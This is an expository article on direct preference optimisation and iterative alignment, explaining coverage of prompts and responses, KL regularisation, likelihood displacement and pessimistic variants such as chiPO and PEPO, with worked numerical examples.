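# Preference Data Coverage and Prompt Breadth in Iterative Alignment of Language Models

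## How a model learns from preference pairs, round by round

Preference training comes late in the development of a language model. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). In preference training, a judge picks the better of two answers to the same request, and the model is trained to make answers like the chosen one more probable. These comparisons are often easier to collect than examples, because most people can tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write a good one. A widely used way of training on comparisons is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. During DPO, the model learns only from the comparisons in the data, so the result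 depends heavily on which requests and answers they include.

Suppose someone gives a language model the prompt "Write a short note asking my neighbour to keep her dog quiet at night." One possible response is a friendly note that mentions the barking and suggests a chat. Another is a curt note that threatens a complaint to the council. The policy is the language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The model writes by sampling a response from those probabilities, one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. A judge, either a person or another model, compares the two notes and picks the friendly one. The prompt, the two responses and the judge's choice form one preference pair.

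### From verdicts to rewards

A single verdict is noisy. Another judge might have liked the curt note, and the same judge might choose differently next week. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, handles this by giving each response a hidden score and letting the gap between two scores set the odds of the verdict:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

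Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $\succ$ means "the judge prefers". The reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time.

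The predicted verdict depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding ten points to every possible note to the neighbour would change no prediction, and DPO relies on this. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out a limit of the model. Because it gives each response a single score, it cannot represent circular preferences, in which judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Groups of people with differing tastes can produce such preferences.

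Before DPO, the usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fitted a separate network, the reward model, to the verdicts, and then adjusted the policy to earn high rewards without straying far from where it began. Written out, they looked for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

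The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The outer average is over prompts drawn from a distribution $\rho$, and the inner one is over responses sampled from the policy. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from it.

KL divergence measures that departure:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

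If only the two notes existed, and the reference policy wrote each half the time while the trained policy wrote the friendly one 80% of the time, the divergence would be 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. It would be zero if the two policies agreed. Researchers call this version "reverse KL" because it averages over the trained policy's own responses, so estimating it requires sampling from that policy. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses instead and comes to about 0.22 in the same example. The penalty is useful because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it has learned from. Without the penalty, the policy will find responses that score well but are badly written.

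### How DPO does without the reward model

RLHF is cumbersome. It needs a reward model, often a further network to steady the learning, and constant sampling. Rafailov and colleagues avoided all of this with some algebra. For any given reward, the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words: take the reference probability of each response, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The term $Z(x)$ does the rescaling. It is a sum over every response the model could possibly write, which makes it hopeless to compute. But the equation can also run in the other direction, with the reward on the left:

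$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a quantity that anyone holding the two policies can calculate, the implicit reward:

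$$\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a response has a high implicit reward if the trained policy gives it more probability than the reference policy did. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model yields the DPO loss, the number that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x, y_w) - \hat{r}(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

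Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $y_w$ is the preferred response (the "winner") and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The policy now in effect serves as its own reward model. In theory, this loses no generality, because Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward the Bradley-Terry model allows has an equivalent of this form, differing at most by a constant for each prompt. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding a dialogue.

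The loss for the two notes takes a few lines of arithmetic. The probabilities here are invented, and β is 0.1.

| Response | Reference policy | Policy in training | Ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly note (preferred) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.041 |
| Curt note (rejected) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.5 | −0.069 |

The implicit rewards differ by 0.110. The logistic function turns this into a probability of 0.527 that the judge prefers the friendly note, and the loss is −ln 0.527, or 0.640. Before training, when the two policies were identical, both implicit rewards were zero and the loss was ln 2, or 0.693. So there has been progress, though not much. (A real response of several hundred tokens has a vanishingly small probability, and software therefore works with logarithms throughout, but the calculation is the same.)

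The example also shows that a smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point. With β at 1, the same four probabilities would already imply a 75% chance that the judge prefers the friendly note. With β at 0.1, reaching 75% would require the policy to shift the relative odds of the two notes by a factor of 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000. However, β values are not comparable across versions of DPO. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a family of open Swiss models, uses 0.1 in one stage of DPO and 25 in another, where the loss adjusts for response length.

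Each training step raises the log-probability of the friendly note and lowers that of the curt one. The size of the push depends on a weight that is 0.5 at the start, close to 1 if the policy ranks the pair the wrong way round by a wide margin, and close to 0 once it ranks the pair as the judge did by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate into poor text without this weighting. The loss includes only these two notes, so the probability of a third, such as one offering to pay for a dog trainer, changes only as a side effect.

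### The loop

In its original form DPO runs once. The developer samples two responses to each prompt from the reference policy, has a judge label them, and trains on the resulting dataset. Iterative alignment repeats the cycle, and each pass is a round:

1. Choose the prompts for this round, from a fixed pool or from a source of new ones.
2. Generate candidate responses to each prompt, two or more.
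3. Choose which pairs of candidates to label. This can be a random draw, or a ranking by an acquisition score, a number computed before labelling that estimates how useful a pair will be.
4. Ask the judge for verdicts.
5. Update the model on the labelled pairs.
6. Start again with the updated model, until the labelling budget or the supply of prompts runs out.

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) follow this order closely in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. They draw a large random batch of prompts, let the latest model write two responses to each, keep the pairs with the highest scores, and have GPT-4 label only those. Collecting 1,000 labels, 100 at a time, would take ten rounds. At each update they retrain from the original weights on every pair gathered so far, reasoning that labels cost more than computation.

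Other developers vary these steps. In the online DPO of Xu and colleagues, a round for the smaller model is a single training step on 256 prompts. The model writes 12 responses to each prompt, a judge model scores them all, and the best and worst become the pair, so labelling comes before the choice of pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from 30 models and updates a reward model in each round to help choose the next pairs. The policy learns only from the finished dataset. For *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral replaced the labels "winner" and "loser" with the judge's estimated probability that each response is the better one.

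Step 2 determines whether the data are offline or on-policy. Offline data are pairs collected before training and not renewed. The Allen Institute for AI built such a set for *Olmo 3* (2025), taking the preferred response to each of 200,000 prompts from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. The model being trained wrote neither response, and no judge compared them, because the developers assumed that the larger model's answer would be better. On-policy data are pairs whose responses come from the current version of the model, so the judgments apply to what it now tends to write. Rafailov and colleagues' original recipe falls between the two when the reference policy writes the responses, because the pairs are on-policy at the first update and become outdated as the policy changes. Renewing the pairs takes more work, since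 every batch needs new responses and new judgments, but developers who have compared the two approaches report better results with on-policy data.

DPO is common but not universal in the training recipes that developers published in 2025 and 2026. *Olmo 3* uses it before reinforcement learning, while *Apertus 1.5* and the reasoning models of *Ministral 3* use it after. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, and the Japanese *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) also include it. The pipelines in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *GLM-5* (2026) and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) have no DPO stage and rely on reinforcement learning, in NVIDIA's case with a separately trained reward model.

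### Missing prompts and missing responses

Coverage is how well the collected data represent the prompts and responses that will come up when people use or judge the trained policy. A dataset can fall short in two ways, which need different remedies.

A dataset of requests for notes to neighbours and landlords, with dozens of responses to each, from grovelling to menacing, has good response coverage, meaning that it covers the possible answers to a given prompt well. Its prompt coverage, which concerns the situations and requests the model may meet, is poor. It has no prompts about what to do for a child's fever, for example, and adding a thousand more requests for notes about a neighbour's dog would not improve its prompt coverage. A dataset with a million varied prompts but only two polite, nearly identical answers to each has the opposite problem. The judge's verdicts on those answers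 would give almost no information about rude, funny or dangerous ones.

New responses to old prompts supply only response coverage. This is easy to overlook in an iterative scheme because the dataset keeps growing. Xu and colleagues took the prompts from an existing preference dataset and discarded the responses. Their smaller model then wrote 12 new responses to each of the 242,688 prompts, about 2.9 million in all. They added no prompts, so the prompt set still contained no images or very long documents.

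A model can still do well where its data has such a gap, depending on how it generalises. Xu and colleagues ran all of their DPO training with the models' "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering, switched off. Training still raised the average score with thinking switched on, by 4.2 points for the smaller model and 6.6 for the larger.

Theoretical work on coverage mostly concerns responses. Song and colleagues, who use the idea to prove that DPO can fail when coverage is incomplete, define their strongest condition by a ratio:

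$$\max_{x,y:\ \rho(x)>0} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, and $C$ is some finite number. If a policy generates a certain note with probability 0.03 and $\mu$ generates it with probability 0.0003, the ratio is 100, and the note is underrepresented in the data. The condition $\rho(x) > 0$ restricts the test to prompts that the prompt distribution can produce. If that distribution covers only notes to neighbours and landlords, the data can pass the test with the lowest possible $C$ and still contain no questions about a fever.

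## Why missing comparisons limit what DPO can learn

Suppose a model can write only three notes to the neighbour: the friendly one, the curt one and a threat to poison the dog. Its reference policy writes the friendly and curt notes 49.5% of the time each, and the threat 1% of the time. The developer collects many comparisons of the friendly and curt notes, and judges prefer the friendly one in two thirds of them. No judge sees the threat. With β = 1, both trained policies below fit the data equally well.

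| | Friendly | Curt | Threat | Average DPO loss | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.637 | 0.20 |
| Policy B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.637 | 3.89 |

Both trained policies write the friendly note twice as often as the curt one, and on these data only this ratio affects the loss. The implicit rewards of the two notes differ by β times the logarithm of the ratio, so the probability of the threat does not enter the calculation. Policies A and B both reach the lowest possible average loss, even though B threatens to poison the dog nine times out of ten.

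Even if the third note were the best of the three, the DPO loss would still be the same for every policy that keeps the two-to-one ratio, however often it writes the third note. The RLHF objective distinguishes between these policies because its reverse KL term covers every note the policy writes, including threats. Of all the policies with the two-to-one ratio, the one closest to the reference policy writes the three notes about 66%, 33% and 1% of the time, which is probably what the developer wanted.

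### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues proved a theorem about this weakness of DPO. Their coverage ratio here compares a policy with the reference policy, which they assume generated the responses in the data. Global coverage holds if a single constant, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$, bounds the ratio for every possible policy. For the three notes the constant is 100, because a policy that always wrote the threat would write it 100 times as often as the reference policy does. If the reference policy never wrote the threat, the constant would be infinite. The constant is far larger for real language models, because it cannot be smaller than the number of possible responses, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens.

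Local coverage is a weaker requirement. It applies the same test only to policies whose reverse KL from the reference policy is at most some value $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}$, and its constant depends on that value. The constant is always finite but may be large, because a policy can have a small KL and still give some responses a much higher probability than the reference policy does. Policy A, for example, has a KL of only 0.20 but writes the threat ten times as often as the reference policy.

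To prove that DPO needs the global version, Song and colleagues assume that training succeeds, in the sense that the implicit rewards match the true ones on the reference policy's responses with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}$. Earlier counterexamples had instead relied on DPO learning the rewards badly, or on judges who never disagree. Their case has three responses, and the reference policy never writes the third. Suppose the implicit rewards of the first two are both $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}$ below the true rewards, which the assumption permits. The policy then gives each of them slightly too little probability, and the remainder goes to the third. With β at 0.1 and a shortfall of only 0.01, the third response gets 9.5%. Since its reference probability is zero, the KL is infinite and the policy's RLHF objective is minus infinity. The same can happen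 with identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO with a different loss.

Minus infinity overstates the harm, because it comes from dividing by zero, and a language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. With small probabilities instead of zeros, the harm is finite, though policy B suggests it can still be serious.

When coverage does hold, there is a limit to how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one, $\pi^*$:

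$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{rlhf}}) = O\big(C_{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}}\big)$$

$J$ is the RLHF objective, and $O$ omits a fixed factor. The quantities under the square roots are mean squared reward errors, averaged over responses from the reference policy. But the shortfall in $J$ depends on reward errors for responses generated by the best policy and the trained policy. The coverage constant converts a bound on the first kind of error into a bound on the second. Halving the bound on the shortfall requires either halving the coverage constant or reducing the mean squared error to a quarter of its value.

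The second bound applies to RLHF, which needs no extra labels because its reward model learns from the same offline comparisons. The constant in this bound is never larger than the global one and may be far smaller, because the bound assumes that all predicted rewards lie between −R′ and R′. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy then cannot exceed 2R′/β, so the constant only has to cover policies within that limit.

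How much this helps depends on β. With β at 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 2, which rules out policy B. With β at 0.1, the limit is 20, which rules out nothing, because even a policy that wrote only threats would be 4.6 away. The comparison between RLHF and DPO is also a little uneven, because a reward model that gave the threat an unlimited reward would ruin RLHF in the same way, and Song and colleagues exclude this by assumption. They defend the assumption on the grounds that practitioners routinely clip or normalise a reward model's output, while DPO's implicit reward is the logarithm of a ratio and has no natural ceiling. This describes practice fairly, but it means that part of RLHF's advantage comes from bounded rewards rather than from sampling.

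### Controlling the KL with unlabelled responses

If an uncontrolled KL is the trouble, one remedy is to measure it during training. This is the idea of hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which Song and colleagues propose as a compromise between DPO and reinforcement learning. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where λ sets the strength of the added penalty. At each step the algorithm computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs. It then has the current model write fresh responses to prompts from the dataset and uses them to estimate the KL. Nobody labels these responses, and there is no reward model. The extra cost is the sampling.

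The first test was summarising Reddit posts, with small Pythia models and GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.17% | 44.90 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.44% | 27.07 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.39% | 68.95 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.50% | 48.98 |

The figures are averages over three runs. For the smaller model, the win rate rose by 4.3 points, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points between runs, so the fall in KL is better established than the gain in quality. For the larger model, both results are fairly clear. When training continued for five passes over the data instead of one, HyPO also drifted less from the reference policy.

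In the second test, Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset whose responses come from many models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, the win rate adjusted for response length was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. The average score over five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks changed little with either method.

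These results fit the theory but confirm little of it. A reverse KL of 27 means that a typical summary is about 500 billion times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy, and a bound with a coverage constant of that size is too loose to be useful. HyPO also had a lower win rate than full reinforcement learning, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better. More fundamentally, HyPO adds no comparisons, so it would hold the third note near 1% whether that note was a threat or the best thing the model could write.

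### Does training reach the bad policy?

The counterexample shows that a bad policy can be consistent with the data. But as Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, it does not show that training ever finds such a policy.

To check this for the three notes, suppose the model keeps a separate score for each note and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Each gradient step on a comparison that the friendly note wins raises its score, lowers the curt note's by the same amount, and leaves the threat's unchanged. When the curt note wins, the two swap roles. Starting from the reference policy, training ends at about 66% for the friendly note, 33% for the curt note and 0.9% for the threat. The threat is slightly rarer than it was under the reference policy, but the result is far from policy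 B.

If the reference policy instead writes the preferred note 5% of the time, the rejected note 90% and the threat 5%, then raising the preferred note's score by 1 and lowering the rejected note's by 1 changes these probabilities to 26%, 64% and 10%. The threat becomes nearly twice as likely, although no judge has seen it and its score has not changed, because it gains some of the probability that the rejected note lost.

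Song and colleagues simulated something similar with 500 responses, each with its own independent score and a random reward. They drew 10,000 preference pairs from only the first 250 responses. During DPO training, the average probability of the other 250 rose, even though the data contained no information about their quality. So training doesn't necessarily find the worst policy that fits the data, but it isn't guaranteed to leave the probabilities of unseen responses unchanged.

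### Extrapolation through shared features

A language model uses the same network weights to produce every response, so a change made for one response also alters others. This can help when comparisons are missing. Song and colleagues give an example in which two numbers (features) describe each of three responses, and both the reward and the policy's scores are weighted sums of these features. Judges compare only the first two responses. The last column assumes that DPO learns the rewards of those two exactly, with β at 1.

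| Response | Features | True reward | Reference policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.333 | 0.0001 |
| Second | (½, ½) | 5.5 | 0.333 | 0.011 |
| Third (never compared) | (0, 1) | 10 | 0.333 | 0.989 |

The reward is the first feature plus ten times the second. (Song and colleagues print these two weights in reverse, which would make the third response the worst and would not produce the behaviour they describe.) The second response's features lie exactly halfway between those of the first and third, so the reward rises by the same amount from the second to the third as from the first to the second. A model that has learned the first increase has therefore also learned that the third response is best, without any comparison involving it. Data that never include the third response cover it completely under a feature-based measure, though they do not cover it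 at all under the density ratio.

In the table, the preferred response in the data loses nearly all its probability. Researchers had already noticed that DPO often makes both responses in a pair less likely, even though it is supposed to promote the preferred one. The example shows that this need not be a malfunction, because the model may have found a response better than either. In a larger simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, Song and colleagues also found that both DPO and reinforcement learning made preferred responses less likely while making the best response, which was not in the data, more likely.

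All this works only if the features still predict the reward outside the training data. For example, if judges prefer a polite note to a curt one, a model could extrapolate to a grovelling note that no judge would choose.

How well DPO generalizes beyond its training comparisons also depends on which features the language model shares between responses. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Both kinds started from the same language models and learned from the same pairs. In a controlled test, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed, and both kinds learned to rank these pairs perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit model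 still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. The likely reason is that raising the probability of one token takes probability from its alternatives, including its synonyms.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one training step on a single pair also raised the probability of close variants of the preferred response, which seems to contradict the preceding point. The variants came from small edits, such as replacing a word or changing the punctuation, and would have kept many of the original tokens. DPO may well carry a preference over to responses that share wording with the preferred one but not to those that share only its meaning.

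On realistic data the contrast is milder, and it reverses for mathematics and code. After training on UltraFeedback, explicit reward models ranked 75% of held-out pairs from the same dataset correctly, against 65% for implicit rewards. With paraphrased or translated responses, explicit models scored 67% and implicit rewards 60%. On mathematics and code, which were further from the training data, implicit rewards did better, with 72% against 62%. Razin, Lin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. They also cite a proof by Im and Li that implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts as long as the responses stay the same, so new responses are, at least in theory, harder to generalise to than new prompts.

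### When the probability goes to the wrong response

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiments used a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. This was mostly harmless because the answers that gained probability were variants such as lowercase "yes". But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes", which has the opposite meaning, was among the answers that gained most.

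The model's output layer holds a vector for each token. A DPO step favours tokens whose vectors point in the same direction as the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction largely cancels the part that expresses the shared meaning. The step may then favour an unrelated token, or one with the opposite meaning.

The same thing happened in safety training, with more serious results. Razin, Malladi and colleagues tried to increase refusals in two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each request, and a judge model preferred refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.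 Refusals on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

Most of the data in this experiment compared one refusal with another, and little of it compared refusing with complying, which was the comparison that mattered. The models had generated all the responses themselves, so sampling from the model does not by itself prevent the problem. A model that behaves well most of the time will often produce two good responses, and the bad ones will be missing from the data.

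To find the harmful pairs in advance, Razin, Malladi and colleagues derived a score that measures how similar the two responses look to the model:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

CHES stands for "centered hidden embedding similarity". $H^+$ is the sum of the internal vectors that the model computes token by token for the preferred response, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected one. The first term grows when the two sums point in similar directions, and the second subtracts the squared length of $H^+$. The researchers split the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained on 512 pairs at a time. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred responses lost. Earlier researchers had suggested counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other, but that count did not predict the losses.

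In the safety experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals seen with the full dataset. It also raised the refusal rate more than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss did. Pairs that contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer tended to score low, while pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score high.

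Razin, Malladi and colleagues infer from DPO's good record in general chat training that displacement is often benign there, so it is not always worth preventing. Displacement may also have more than one cause. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of it to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities collapse, lowering the probability of the whole response, and reduces it by adding a term to the loss.

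### How much coverage is really necessary?

Global coverage is a demanding condition because it includes every policy, even absurd ones that nobody would want to learn. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, asked whether DPO's failures come from a lack of information in the data or from an algorithm that uses the information badly. Their answer puts much of the blame on the algorithm. They measure the coverage of a single policy by an average ratio:

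$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

For the three notes, this value is 1.11 for the sensible policy that writes them 66%, 33% and 1% of the time. It is about 83 for policy B and 100 for a policy that writes only threats. With DPO, the amount of data needed for a guarantee depends on the largest value for any policy, here 100. With a better algorithm, it could depend only on the value for the policy one hopes to match, here 1.11. Theorists call the first requirement "all-policy concentrability" and the second "single-policy concentrability". An algorithm that needs only the second usually relies on pessimism, which means treating a response as poor unless there is good evidence in the data that it isn't.

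Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to produce pessimism, because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO so that the implicit reward becomes

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

With β at 1, policy B implies that the threat's reward is higher than the friendly note's by 6.6 under DPO and by 97.5 under χPO. If the developer knows that no two rewards differ by more than, say, 10, χPO can rule out policy B but DPO cannot. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO needs only single-policy coverage if judges follow the Bradley-Terry model. For general preferences, which may be circular, they prove that no algorithm can have such a guarantee.

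Their proof assumes that the responses in the dataset came from the reference policy. This is not true of UltraFeedback and many similar datasets, because other companies' models wrote the responses and their probabilities are unavailable. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for this assumption with a method called PEPO. It divides the pairs into a few subsets and trains a separate policy on each with a slightly more cautious version of DPO. To generate text, it gives each response the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns, after adjusting for scale, and then rescales the results, so a response that only one policy favours stays rare.

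With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO beat the initial model 76.1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with a supervised fine-tuning term. With a Mistral model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. These figures come from each method's best epoch, so they don't show how much the method degrades if training goes on too long. Separate curves show that DPO's win rate rises for a few epochs and then drops, while PEPO's levels off once the ensemble has enough policies.

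PEPO's guarantee is of limited use for language models because it treats every prompt and response as a separate case with nothing in common, and the amount of data it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. Barla and colleagues say the most important open question their work raises is how to extend the guarantee to general models without knowing where the data came from. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), which also proves some results under single-policy coverage, points out that earlier pessimistic algorithms had to work out a set of plausible reward functions and then optimise against the worst of them, which does not scale to language models.

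Pessimism lowers the amount of coverage needed, but some is still necessary. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound for any method that learns from $n$ pairs sampled from the starting policy. In the worst case, the method's error, measured as the KL divergence between the target policy and the learned one, shrinks no faster than $C/n$, where $C$ measures how poorly the starting policy covers policies like the target. If $C$ is 100 times as large, the developer needs 100 times as many pairs for the same accuracy. In the cases the paper constructs, $C$ grows exponentially with the distance between the starting policy and the target. The bound does not apply to methods that draw new pairs from the updated policy in each round.

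Even with full coverage, DPO can fail because a real model cannot represent every possible policy. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy produces each a third of the time, so all three are well covered. But the model has only one adjustable parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It cannot make the first response more likely without making the second, which is the best, less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ to fit them. With β at 1, the policy's probabilities become about 67%, 9% and 24%, and its average reward falls from 2 to 1.85.

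The judges in this example made no systematic errors, and more data in the same proportions would not help. When a model cannot fit all the comparisons at once, DPO gives priority to those that occur most often. The model can therefore learn the wrong preferences from a dataset that includes every relevant comparison, if the important ones are rare. To address this, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss to absorb what the model cannot represent. It did better than DPO on held-out human preferences.

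## Measuring what a preference dataset covers

A developer cannot calculate the coverage constants in these theorems for a real dataset. If both policies are available, the density ratio of a single response is easy to calculate from the probabilities they assign to it. But the constants require the largest ratio over every possible response, and a random sample will almost certainly miss the responses where the ratio is highest. Average ratios are also hard to estimate, because the ratio for long responses varies by many orders of magnitude and a few samples determine the result. For datasets such as UltraFeedback, even the ratio for a single response is unknown. There is also no formula for the probability of a given prompt, such as a question about a child's fever. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, call uniform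 coverage of all prompts and responses impossible for existing datasets.

Developers can measure how the compared responses differ in a limited number of features, such as politeness or length. Kim and colleagues define coverage in terms of these differences. Their constant is the smallest $C$ for which the target policy's features vary, in every direction, at most $C$ times as much as those of the policy that produced the data. This constant is never larger than the highest density ratio and may be much smaller, as in the earlier example with shared features.

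### From a pair to a direction

Let $\phi(x,y)$ be a vector of $d$ numbers that describes response $y$ to prompt $x$. For a language model, these could be the last layer's internal values after it has read both texts. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, treat these features as fixed and assume that the policy depends on them through a single vector of weights, $\theta$:

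$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto e^{\phi(x,y)^\top \theta}$$

To get probabilities, one divides by the sum of this quantity over all responses. Like $Z(x)$ in the derivation of DPO, this sum cancels in the ratio of the two responses' probabilities:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = z^\top \theta, \qquad z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$$

DPO's prediction for the pair depends on the trained policy only through $z^\top\theta$. A verdict therefore gives information about $\theta$ only along $z$, and none about the weights of features on which the two responses agree.

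This has an awkward consequence for prompts. Suppose a developer describes the prompt and the response separately and adds the two descriptions, so that $\phi(x,y) = p(x) + q(y)$. Then

$$z = p(x) + q(y_1) - p(x) - q(y_2) = q(y_1) - q(y_2)$$

and the prompt has disappeared. A polite and a curt answer about a fever give the same $z$ as a polite and a curt note about a dog, so a dataset with only dog prompts appears to cover both. A model with such features could not learn that bluntness is welcome in one situation and rude in another. The remedy is to use features that combine the two texts. For example, the product of "the prompt describes an illness" and "the response advises seeing a doctor" can differ between two responses only if the prompt is about illness. No number of dog notes will make it vary.

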